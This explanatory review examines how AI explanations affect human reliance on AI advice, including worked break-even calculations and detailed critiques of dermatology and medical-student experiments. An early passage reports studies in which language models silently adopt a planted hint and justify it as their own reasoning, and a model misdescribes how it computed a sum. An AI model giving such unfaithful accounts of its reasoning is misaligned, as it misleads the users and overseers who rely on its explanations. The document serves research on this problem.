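# How AI-generated explanations persuade human readers, and how far readers can rely on them

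## What it means to rely on an explanation, and how it is measured

An AI explanation consists of the reasons an AI system gives a reader to support its answer. A system that flags fake hotel reviews may highlight the words that weighed most in its decision. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, may write a paragraph arguing for its answer or a chain-of-thought, a series of reasoning steps leading to the answer. An answer shown without reasons, with or without a confidence score, is a bare prediction.

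People use the reasons an AI gives to decide whether to accept its answer. A doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, or a fact-checker reading a verdict on a claim, usually cannot see how the system works and has to judge from what is on the screen. Researchers hoped explanations would improve that judgement, because good reasons would reassure readers when the answer was right and odd ones would make them suspicious when it was wrong. Many experiments have found instead that explanations make readers agree with the AI more, including when it is wrong. Distinguishing better judgement from increased agreement requires some definitions and simple calculations.

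### Persuasive, correct, faithful, verifiable

An explanation is persuasive if it makes the reader more likely to accept the answer, and correct if its reasons are true and support the answer. It is faithful if it describes how the model actually produced the answer. It is verifiable to the degree that the reader can use it to tell whether the answer is right.

An explanation can be unfaithful to how a model reached its answer and still give a correct reason to believe that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older LLM from the company Anthropic, on problems such as 36 + 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table ("something near 36" plus "something near 60"). When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding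 digit by digit and carrying the one. This explanation is unfaithful to the model's computation, but it correctly justifies the answer, 95, and readers can check it by doing the addition themselves.

Conversely, an explanation can be faithful without helping readers check the system's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a system that labels a film review as positive and highlights the opening line, where the reviewer is wowed by the special effects. The highlight may faithfully show what led the system to its label, but it doesn't show that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

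Researchers disagree about how often LLM explanations are unfaithful. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers slip a hint such as "the answer is C" into the question. Models usually adopt the hinted answer and then argue for it as if they had worked it out. In one such test, cited by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a factor may be merely incomplete, since any short text has to compress a very large computation. They had small models explain the same answers repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata. Compression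 therefore explains some of the omissions but not all of them, and readers normally see only one explanation.

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. Faithfulness matters more to someone debugging the system or looking for hidden bias. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable, and from utility, which is whether it helps them do what they set out to do, such as decide more accurately. Experiments on reliance are meant to measure utility.

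### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

All of these terms describe behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust cannot measure them. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

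Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on the outcome. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, it was appropriate to accept the advice in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the reader follows whichever party, human or AI, is more likely to be right. Their objection is strongest for individual decisions about an uncertain future. Over many cases with known answers, this kind of luck largely averages out, and most experiments still grade reliance by outcome.

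There is a further problem with simply counting how often people end up agreeing with right and wrong advice. A reader who agrees with the AI may have been persuaded, or may have thought the same all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, and they count only the cases where the reader and the AI started out in disagreement. This yields two rates:

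- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the reader started wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the reader switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the reader started right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the reader held firm.

A perfect reader would score 100% on both. Someone who always gives in scores 100% and 0%.

### A worked example

In an example with 100 yes-or-no decisions, the AI is right on 80 and the reader, working alone, is right on 60. In this example, the reader never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

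| Before the advice | Cases | After the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Reader keeps the answer | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Reader switches on 24 | 24 |
| Only the reader right | 10 | Reader holds firm on 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Reader keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The final score of 78 is 18 points higher than the reader's score alone and 2 points lower than the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues explain that to beat the AI, the reader must correct its wrong answers more often than they reject its right ones. Here the reader corrects 4 and rejects 6, so the score is 80 + 4 − 6 = 78. If the reader had kept their own correct answer in 7 cases instead of 4, the pair would have scored 81, higher than either alone. Researchers call this complementary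 performance.

The same behaviour can give quite different over-reliance rates under different definitions. The reader over-relied in 6 of 10 cases by the method above. An older method counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, including the 10 cases where the reader was wrong from the start, and gives 16 of 20. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each method, so over-reliance figures from different papers are often not comparable.

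Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Adding highlighted words to the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the low switching rates may partly reflect the method, because people who have already committed to an answer tend to stick to it. In ordinary use, people often see the AI's answer first.

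### When more agreement pays

Suppose the score of 78 came from bare predictions, and the designer now adds explanations. Let p be the AI's accuracy, as a share of all cases. Call the rise in the reader's accuracy on cases where the AI is right the gain, and the fall on cases where it is wrong the loss, both in percentage points. Since the AI is right in a share p of cases and wrong in the remaining 1 − p, the overall change in accuracy is:

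net effect = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Suppose the explanations do nothing but persuade. The reader now switches on 27 of the 30 cases instead of 24, but holds firm on only 2 of the 10 instead of 4. Accuracy rises from 74 out of 80 to 77 out of 80 where the AI is right, a gain of 3.75 points, and falls from 4 out of 20 to 2 out of 20 where it is wrong, a loss of 10 points. The net effect is 0.8 × 3.75 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 point, so the score rises to 79 even though the reader has become more credulous.

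Setting the net effect to zero gives the accuracy at which the explanation starts to pay:

break-even accuracy = loss / (gain + loss)

In the example this is 10 / 13.75, or about 73%. With a less accurate AI, the same explanation would do harm.

But errors are rarely equally harmful. In cancer screening, an explanation might lead to more missed tumours but fewer needless biopsies. If each added mistake does k times as much harm as each prevented one, the loss is multiplied by k, and the break-even accuracy becomes k × loss / (gain + k × loss). With k = 2, it rises to about 84%, so explanations that helped when the AI was right 80% of the time now do more harm than good.

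*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that draws on several kinds of input. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%. Treating these as changes in accuracy gives a gain of 4.7 points, a loss of 2.3 points, and a break-even accuracy of about 33%. The loss is too small to distinguish from zero, but at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval it would be roughly 8.5 points, which would raise the break-even accuracy to about 64%.

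Such a result doesn't establish that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. The researchers tested this directly and detected no difference between how explanations affected acceptance of right advice and how they affected acceptance of wrong advice. In the hotel review study, Schemmer and colleagues inferred from the stable self-reliance rate that people were doing more than relying on the AI more often. The evidence for that inference is weak, because a study of 200 people could have missed a drop in the rate.

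The formula also helps apply laboratory results to real use. Experimenters often include extra AI errors so that they have enough to study. The hotel-review system was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews on which it was right half the time. Researchers can reweight the gain and loss from such a study using the system's real accuracy, but this assumes that readers would behave the same way with a more reliable system, which is far from certain.

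### The early finding

For some years, studies repeatedly found that people made better decisions when they were given an AI's explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people. When the task was to spot deceptive reviews, for example, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is that accurate, almost anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score.

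So they chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and everyone who received AI help saw at least its answer and confidence score. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the answer and confidence score alone in any of the tasks, even when a human expert had prepared them.

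Average accuracy stayed flat, but explanations tended to raise it when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception: explaining the AI's chosen answer improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to discount the AI.

### Two accounts of when explanations help

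Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. In their maze example, if an AI says only that a way out exists, the reader must either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the reader can check whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is faster than finding one, and the reader needs to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails.

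Whether a reader can verify an answer depends on the question as much as on the explanation. If the question is which of a maze's three exits is nearest, one drawn path is not enough to check the answer; Fok and Weld expect that the reader would need the shortest path to all three. They doubt that any explanation could make the answer checkable for many important tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Verifiability is also a matter of degree. They argue that a drawing that showed only 90% of the path through a maze might still save enough effort to help.

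In support, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. All five in which it did showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 showed none, and in the remaining three, people did as well without the explanations. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people check an AI's answer when being right is valuable enough to justify the effort. An explanation therefore makes no difference if checking it takes as long as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave only its answer, over-reliance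 was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares and hard to solve alone, showing the AI's path reduced over-reliance. It made no difference on small mazes or on medium ones, where the researchers had expected a reduction. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money.

The two accounts agree about mazes but differ on the effect of motivation. If readers weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, higher stakes should make them more careful with the same explanation. In Fok and Weld's view, more care doesn't help when an explanation gives readers no way to check the answer. The maze studies cannot settle which account is right, because whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path visibly went through a wall, which proved the error.

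*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how LLMs changed the problem of reliance. Their text is fluent and often confident even when it is wrong, and readers can mistake polish for reliability. An answer may be partly correct, or argue for two options without recommending either. In a long conversation, there may be no single moment when the user accepts or rejects an answer, so researchers can't calculate rates of acceptance and rejection. For open-ended work, Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of the model's text people keep, whether they click on its sources, and how things turn out for them later. To separate the effect of persuasive writing from that of correct writing, they recommend controlled studies with planted errors. Because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong, they can measure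 the gain from relying on correct answers separately from the loss from relying on wrong ones.

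## Skin images judged by lay people, students and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations on readers with very different amounts of medical knowledge. They used skin diagnosis, where specialists can independently confirm which of an AI's answers are wrong. They showed 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students photographs of skin conditions with an AI's diagnosis and, for most participants, an explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures below come from the December 2025 preprint. A trade-press article, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives five of the main results from the published version, and all five match the preprint.

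### Tasks, displays and order

The lay people decided whether a spot was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). A tutorial first taught them the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 images. The AI was right on 10 of them, or 83.3%, close to the 85% it scored in testing.

The physicians and students had a much harder task. They typed three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, most of which showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease, and a lymphoma that appears in the skin. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis is correct, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which any of the three is correct. Xu and colleagues selected the images so that the AI was right about 79% of the time.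 In testing, its accuracy on the four conditions, weighted equally, was 47.8%.

Each participant saw one of four displays:

- Bare prediction: the AI's diagnosis and its confidence score.
- Heat map: a coloured overlay on the photograph, marking the areas that contributed most to the prediction.
- Similar images: three other photographs with the same diagnosis as the one the AI had chosen.
- LLM text: a short list of reasons in plain language, written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images.

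An image classifier, not the LLM, made the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label and told it to explain the diagnosis. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, and they used the same instructions when the label was wrong. GPT-4V therefore wrote its justification after the diagnosis, without access to what had led the classifier to it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident. They ran the experiments between March and September 2024, so the results concern an LLM that is now several generations old.

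Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. In the human-first order, participants made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's answer and diagnosed again. In the AI-first order, they saw the AI's answer with the photograph from the start, then reconsidered with that answer hidden. Participants were randomly assigned to one of eight groups, one for each combination of the four displays and two orders. Comparisons of accuracy with and without AI come from the human-first order, because only participants in that order made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

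The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the AI's answer.

| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all images | Physicians, top-1 | Physicians, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
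| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

### Lay people

Across all four displays, AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

LLM text produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The text therefore helps on balance if the AI is right more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of the time. This AI was right 83.3% of the time, so the net gain was 2.9 points. That gain would disappear if each added mistake did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each prevented one. A missed melanoma could easily be that much worse than a needless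 visit to a doctor, but Xu and colleagues do not report which kind of mistake the text added.

The 58% is a rough figure, because the extra gain, the extra loss and the overall advantage were all statistically non-significant after adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics. Xu and colleagues did find a significant result when they combined the two effects. The gap in accuracy between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong was 11.3 points wider with LLM text than with the bare prediction (p = 0.032). When there are only two possible answers, agreeing with the AI raises accuracy if it is right and lowers it if it is wrong, so a wider gap means more agreement. The evidence that LLM text made lay people agree with the AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence for the extra gain or the extra loss alone.

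Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong prediction hurts lay people more than a right one helps them. That is true per image, but it doesn't mean they found wrong advice more convincing. Someone who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a correct prediction on 30 images in 100 and with a wrong one on 70, so wrong advice can change more of their answers.

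A rough calculation can allow for this by assuming that lay people started with 69.7% accuracy on both kinds of image and never moved away from the AI's answer. With the bare prediction, they would then have accepted right advice in 28% of disagreements (8.6 / 30.3) and wrong advice in 21% (14.6 / 69.7). With LLM text, the figures would be 44% and 30%. On these assumptions, lay people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and the text made them accept both more often. But images that mislead a classifier may also be hard for people. If lay people started with fewer correct answers on those images, they gave up a larger share of those answers than this calculation suggests.

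### Why the text was hard to check

Xu and colleagues found that the LLM rarely invented features. More often, it cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual-looking but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. A reader can confirm this mismatch in the photograph, but the diagnosis can still be wrong because benign moles can be asymmetrical too. In the maze experiments, a wrong path visibly crossed a wall, but a wrong diagnosis need not contain a visible error. GPT-4V's prompt also included an instruction to follow the ABCDE rule, so its reasons matched the checklist that the lay people had just learned.

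Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar images and LLM texts for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis, and agreed only moderately. Xu and colleagues classed an explanation as low-quality if its average rating fell below 3 out of 5 on either scale. When the AI was right but the explanation was low-quality, LLM text raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and about 9 points more than similar images. Among high-quality explanations of correct diagnoses, LLM text had no significant advantage.

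Xu and colleagues describe this as misplaced trust, but in these cases the poor text supported a correct diagnosis, so people did better by following it. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was poor, LLM text did not do significantly more harm than the other two kinds of explanation. When the AI was wrong and the dermatologists had rated the explanation highly, LLM text did more harm than heat maps, by 12 points. This is more worrying because screening out poor explanations would not prevent it.

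Press accounts claim more than the preprint does on this point. Zewe writes that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The reported tests compare LLM text with heat maps and similar images of the same quality, so they do not show that poor text persuades better than good text. Digital Health Insights describes the low-quality explanations as intentional, but the LLM wrote each text once, and the texts were classed as good or poor afterwards using the dermatologists' ratings.

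When the AI was wrong, LLM text also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy, so their doubt became a less useful warning that they might be mistaken.

### Primary care physicians

Without AI, the physicians' top-1 accuracy was 11.5% and their top-3 accuracy was 16.1%. These scores are low partly because the physicians had only a photograph, with no medical history and no chance to examine the patient. In a similar task in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh et al., 2024), board-certified dermatologists included the right disease among their three diagnoses only 38% of the time.

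The AI's answer raised the physicians' top-1 accuracy by about 21 percentage points, to roughly 33%, and their top-3 accuracy by 43.5 points, to roughly 60%. The AI's wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, however they were displayed.

The physicians still scored far below the AI, which was right about 79% of the time. Their top-3 accuracy rose twice as much as their top-1 accuracy, which suggests that they often listed the AI's correct diagnosis second or third. By the standards of this experiment, their main failing was under-reliance. But they could not have known that the researchers had chosen images on which the AI did well. Their caution would have made more sense if the AI had performed at its usual accuracy, about 48% on the four main conditions. Xu and colleagues note that a weak AI can also widen the gap in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin. In the study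 by Groh and colleagues, an AI that was 47% accurate widened this gap among primary care physicians, while one that was 84% accurate narrowed it.

Physicians' top-1 accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 points with LLM text. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) repeats this, but top-3 accuracy rose most with heat maps. Neither article mentions that the top-1 difference between the bare prediction and LLM text is not statistically significant, though Digital Health Insights does. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 20.7 points worse with LLM text to 4.4 points better. The results give no reason to think explanations made physicians more accurate, but they don't establish that explanations made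 them less accurate.

LLM text raised the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy to 0.49, from 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, every display except LLM text weakened this relationship. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the LLM and so thought harder about its reasons.

The paper calls this correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy better calibration, but correlation is a looser standard. It shows that confidence and accuracy rise together, which could be true even if all the physicians were far too sure of themselves. LLM text raised physicians' confidence more than any other display (by 3.5 points) and their accuracy least. The correlation is also based on a few dozen physicians at most.

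### Whether expertise protects

Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge acts as a "cognitive firewall". They argue that a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This account is plausible, but the physicians' results support it less strongly than they appear to.

The physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so even if they had followed every wrong prediction, they could not have lost the 21.1 points that lay people lost when LLM text supported a wrong answer. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, so ten physicians together would have had only about three correct first answers for the AI to overturn.

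The AI can also persuade a physician without changing their accuracy. When there are dozens of possible diseases, a physician can replace their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI. This cannot happen when the only choices are melanoma and mole. The preprint includes images on which physicians followed the AI to a wrong answer, but its main analysis measures changes in accuracy, not how often physicians adopted the AI's mistakes.

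A similar problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only on images that the AI also got right. The label is meant to identify people who follow the AI regardless, but it also applies to people who could not have answered correctly anyway. If the AI gets two images wrong, a physician who ignores it and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of missing both (0.885 × 0.885), and so will usually count as deferential. The chance is only about 9% for a lay person who ignores the AI and is right 69.7% of the time.

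The physicians' results show that the "deferential" label depends strongly on knowledge. Before seeing the AI's answer, non-deferential physicians were about 19 points more accurate than deferential ones, a gap larger than the average physician's score. Among lay people, the deferential group started at 65.8% and the others at 72.5%. Zewe reports that the most deferential users performed worst without AI. Part of that result comes from the definition, because people avoid the label by correctly judging an image that the AI got wrong.

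Medical students are a fairer comparison with physicians because both groups did the same task, so a difference in task cannot explain why their results differ. Xu and colleagues report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among students and physicians who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = 0.005). The label "deferential" is still a problem, because a student who has never learned to recognise pityriasis rosea will tend to count as deferential with or without the AI's influence.

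Deference did not fall steadily with experience either. In the preprint, people with 10 to 20 years of experience had a deferential share about 16 points lower than those with one to three years, but people with 5 to 10 years, and those with more than 20, did not differ significantly from that one-to-three-year group. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news item from the lead author's department, nevertheless states that resilience scaled directly with clinical experience.

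Other research on skin diagnosis gives some support to the idea that people with less knowledge follow AI more, whether it is right or wrong. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI help raised the share of cancers that generalists caught from 64.6% to 92.5%. Expert dermatologists improved only from 84.2% to 86.3%, although they also had less room to improve. Generalists also raised more false alarms with AI help, while experts did not.

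Specialists can benefit from explanations too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. But twenty of them did worse with explanations, and the overall average doesn't show how accurate the group was when the AI was wrong.

Expertise does not fully protect readers, however. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in other fields of medicine, wrong AI advice has misled experts too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) reports both effects in a study of physicians.

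### Seeing the AI's answer first

Among physicians who saw LLM text, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher in the AI-first order than in the human-first order. Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than the one between physicians and students, because people who could not have recognised the diseases were equally likely to be assigned to either order. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point difference is only three or four people. Adjusting for the physicians' characteristics reduced the difference to 12 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.150). Among physicians who saw only the bare prediction, order made almost no difference. Among lay people, the deferential share was on average 8.4 points higher in the AI-first order, which was also not statistically significant.

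Final accuracy was much the same in both orders. The adjusted difference was 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and either could easily be due to chance. However, people in the human-first order could still see the AI's answer when they gave their final answer, while those in the AI-first order had to remember it.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI likewise reports that physicians deferred particularly strongly when the LLM text was shown first. The data point in that direction but are too limited to support either statement. Answering first may also have a drawback. Schemmer and colleagues suspected that people in their own study tended to stick to their first answer, which would preserve wrong answers as well as right ones. The physicians here began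 with the right diagnosis in only about one case in nine, so most of the answers preserved would be wrong.

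## Medical students given correct and misleading explanations

The physicians in the dermatology study began with so few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could hardly lower their scores. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested readers with a higher starting accuracy. Its participants were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital, who answered 61.7% of questions correctly on a preliminary test.

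Each student then worked through 15 exam cases, which gave 3,855 decisions. Khanna and colleagues call these decisions diagnoses, but the task was to pick the right medicine from five options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied the advice and was correct about 73% of the time. Students divided 100 percentage points among the five options according to how likely each seemed, saw the AI's advice, and then divided the points again. In this study, "accuracy" means the probability a student gave to the right medicine.

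Every student received AI advice. A randomly chosen half saw only the recommendation, and the other half also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. The results therefore show the effect of adding reasons to the advice, but not how the advice itself changed students' unaided judgement.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
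| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The net effect is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about +3.3 points. The break-even accuracy is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%, so these explanations would have helped overall even with a much less accurate AI. At 73% accuracy, the benefit would disappear only if each added mistake were about 3.5 times as harmful as each prevented one.

Students averaged about 68% without explanations and about 71% with them. The explanations raised scores by bringing students closer to copying the AI. A student who always followed the AI's recommendation fully would have scored about 73%.

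*AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the same paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, also reports what students believed before they saw any advice. (Its abstract gives effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points, but its results table matches the one above.) Most of the change in their beliefs, both helpful and harmful, came from the recommendation itself rather than the explanation. When students' first choice was right and the AI was wrong, they initially gave the right medicine a probability of 79.9%. This fell to 35.7% after a recommendation alone and to 21.3% after one with an explanation. When students' first choice was wrong and the AI was right, the probability rose from 8.4% to 74.6% after a recommendation alone and to 88.4% after one with an explanation.

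Some students saw two options with percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, adding explanations lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. The standard errors of the two losses are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues, who had expected the percentages to encourage caution, still conclude that explanations turn the AI's stated doubt into false certainty. But among students who saw explanations, those given percentages did better on wrong advice than those given a single recommendation (11.6% against 7.3%), perhaps because the second drug was sometimes the right one.

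### Do right and wrong explanations persuade equally?

Khanna and colleagues argue that an LLM writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers because it does not detect which of its answers are wrong. They contrast this with a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, which found that people's explanations to each other favour the truth, largely because people give richer explanations for correct answers. If Khanna and colleagues are right, students who treat a good explanation as a sign of a correct answer will trust the AI too much.

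Their model starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It is simplest in odds, meaning a probability divided by the probability of the opposite. If the AI recommends a medicine, a student's odds on that medicine should become:

new odds = old odds × 4μ / (1 − μ)

Here μ is the AI's accuracy, and the 4 appears because the model assumes the AI's errors fall evenly across four wrong options. An explanation multiplies the new odds by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how much q sways the student. Khanna and colleagues assume that q is the same on average for right and wrong advice.

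No one rated the explanations, so this equality is an assumption. The LLM's failure to detect its own errors does not imply it either, because the facts of a case may fit the right medicine better, which would make a convincing argument for it easier to write.

The researchers measured each student's response by calculating how accurate a perfect user of Bayes' rule would have to think the AI was to change their beliefs as much as the student did. For example, a student who thinks a medicine has a 30% chance of being the right choice should raise that to about 82% when an AI with 73% accuracy recommends it. A student who raises it to 90% is treating the AI as 84% accurate.

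By this measure, students treated correct advice as 83.9% accurate without an explanation and 88.2% accurate with one. They treated wrong advice as 75.8% accurate without an explanation and 79.2% accurate with one. The paper's headline claim is that students treated explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. That figure is the difference between 88.2% and the advice's true accuracy of 73%, so it applies only to correct advice, and 10.9 of the 15.2 points were present without an explanation.

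A student who recognises sound reasoning can also be justified in trusting a particular answer more than the AI's average of 73%. Ideally, a reader would treat right advice as nearly certain and dismiss wrong advice. Explanations raised trust by about 4 points for right advice and 3 for wrong, which is better evidence that they were about equally persuasive in both cases.

Khanna and colleagues go further and argue that explanations impaired students' ability to tell good advice from bad. Explanations increased the size of students' belief changes almost three times as much for wrong advice as for right advice. But students disagreed with wrong advice more often to begin with, so their beliefs had further to move. The implied-accuracy measure accounts for students' initial beliefs and shows no such imbalance.

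The results of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* don't settle whether correct and misleading explanations are equally persuasive. The small drop in rejection of wrong advice is consistent with equal persuasion, but also with explanations having no effect on whether students reject wrong advice.

Explanations also made the students in Wuhan more confident. On a scale from 0.2 (all five options equally likely) to 1 (complete certainty), their average confidence rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. Students were still less confident after wrong advice, but the difference shrank from 0.050 to 0.036.

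### Who gained and who lost

Khanna and colleagues divided students by the accuracy and confidence of their first answers, splitting each at the median. The table shows the effect of explanations in percentage points. The net effect is calculated for an AI that is right 73% of the time.

| Students' first answers | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
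| More accurate, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less accurate, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The less accurate but confident students, whom the paper calls "overconfident novices", gained most from explanations because they were often wrong and the explanations helped change their minds. The accurate but unsure students, whom it calls "humble experts", lost most when the AI erred. In those cases, they kept 22.4% on the right medicine without explanations but only 10.0% with them.

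This analysis was exploratory. Confident students gained significantly more from explanations of correct advice, but the extra harm to accurate students when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant in the regression. The net loss of 0.7 points among students who were accurate but unsure could easily be due to chance. Accurate students also had more right answers to lose.

Khanna and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing explanations only to less competent users. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 points if everyone saw explanations. But 4.7 points is the gain among the less accurate half of students. The other half would see no explanations and gain nothing, so the average gain across all students would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from showing explanations to everyone.

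### Deliberately misleading explanations

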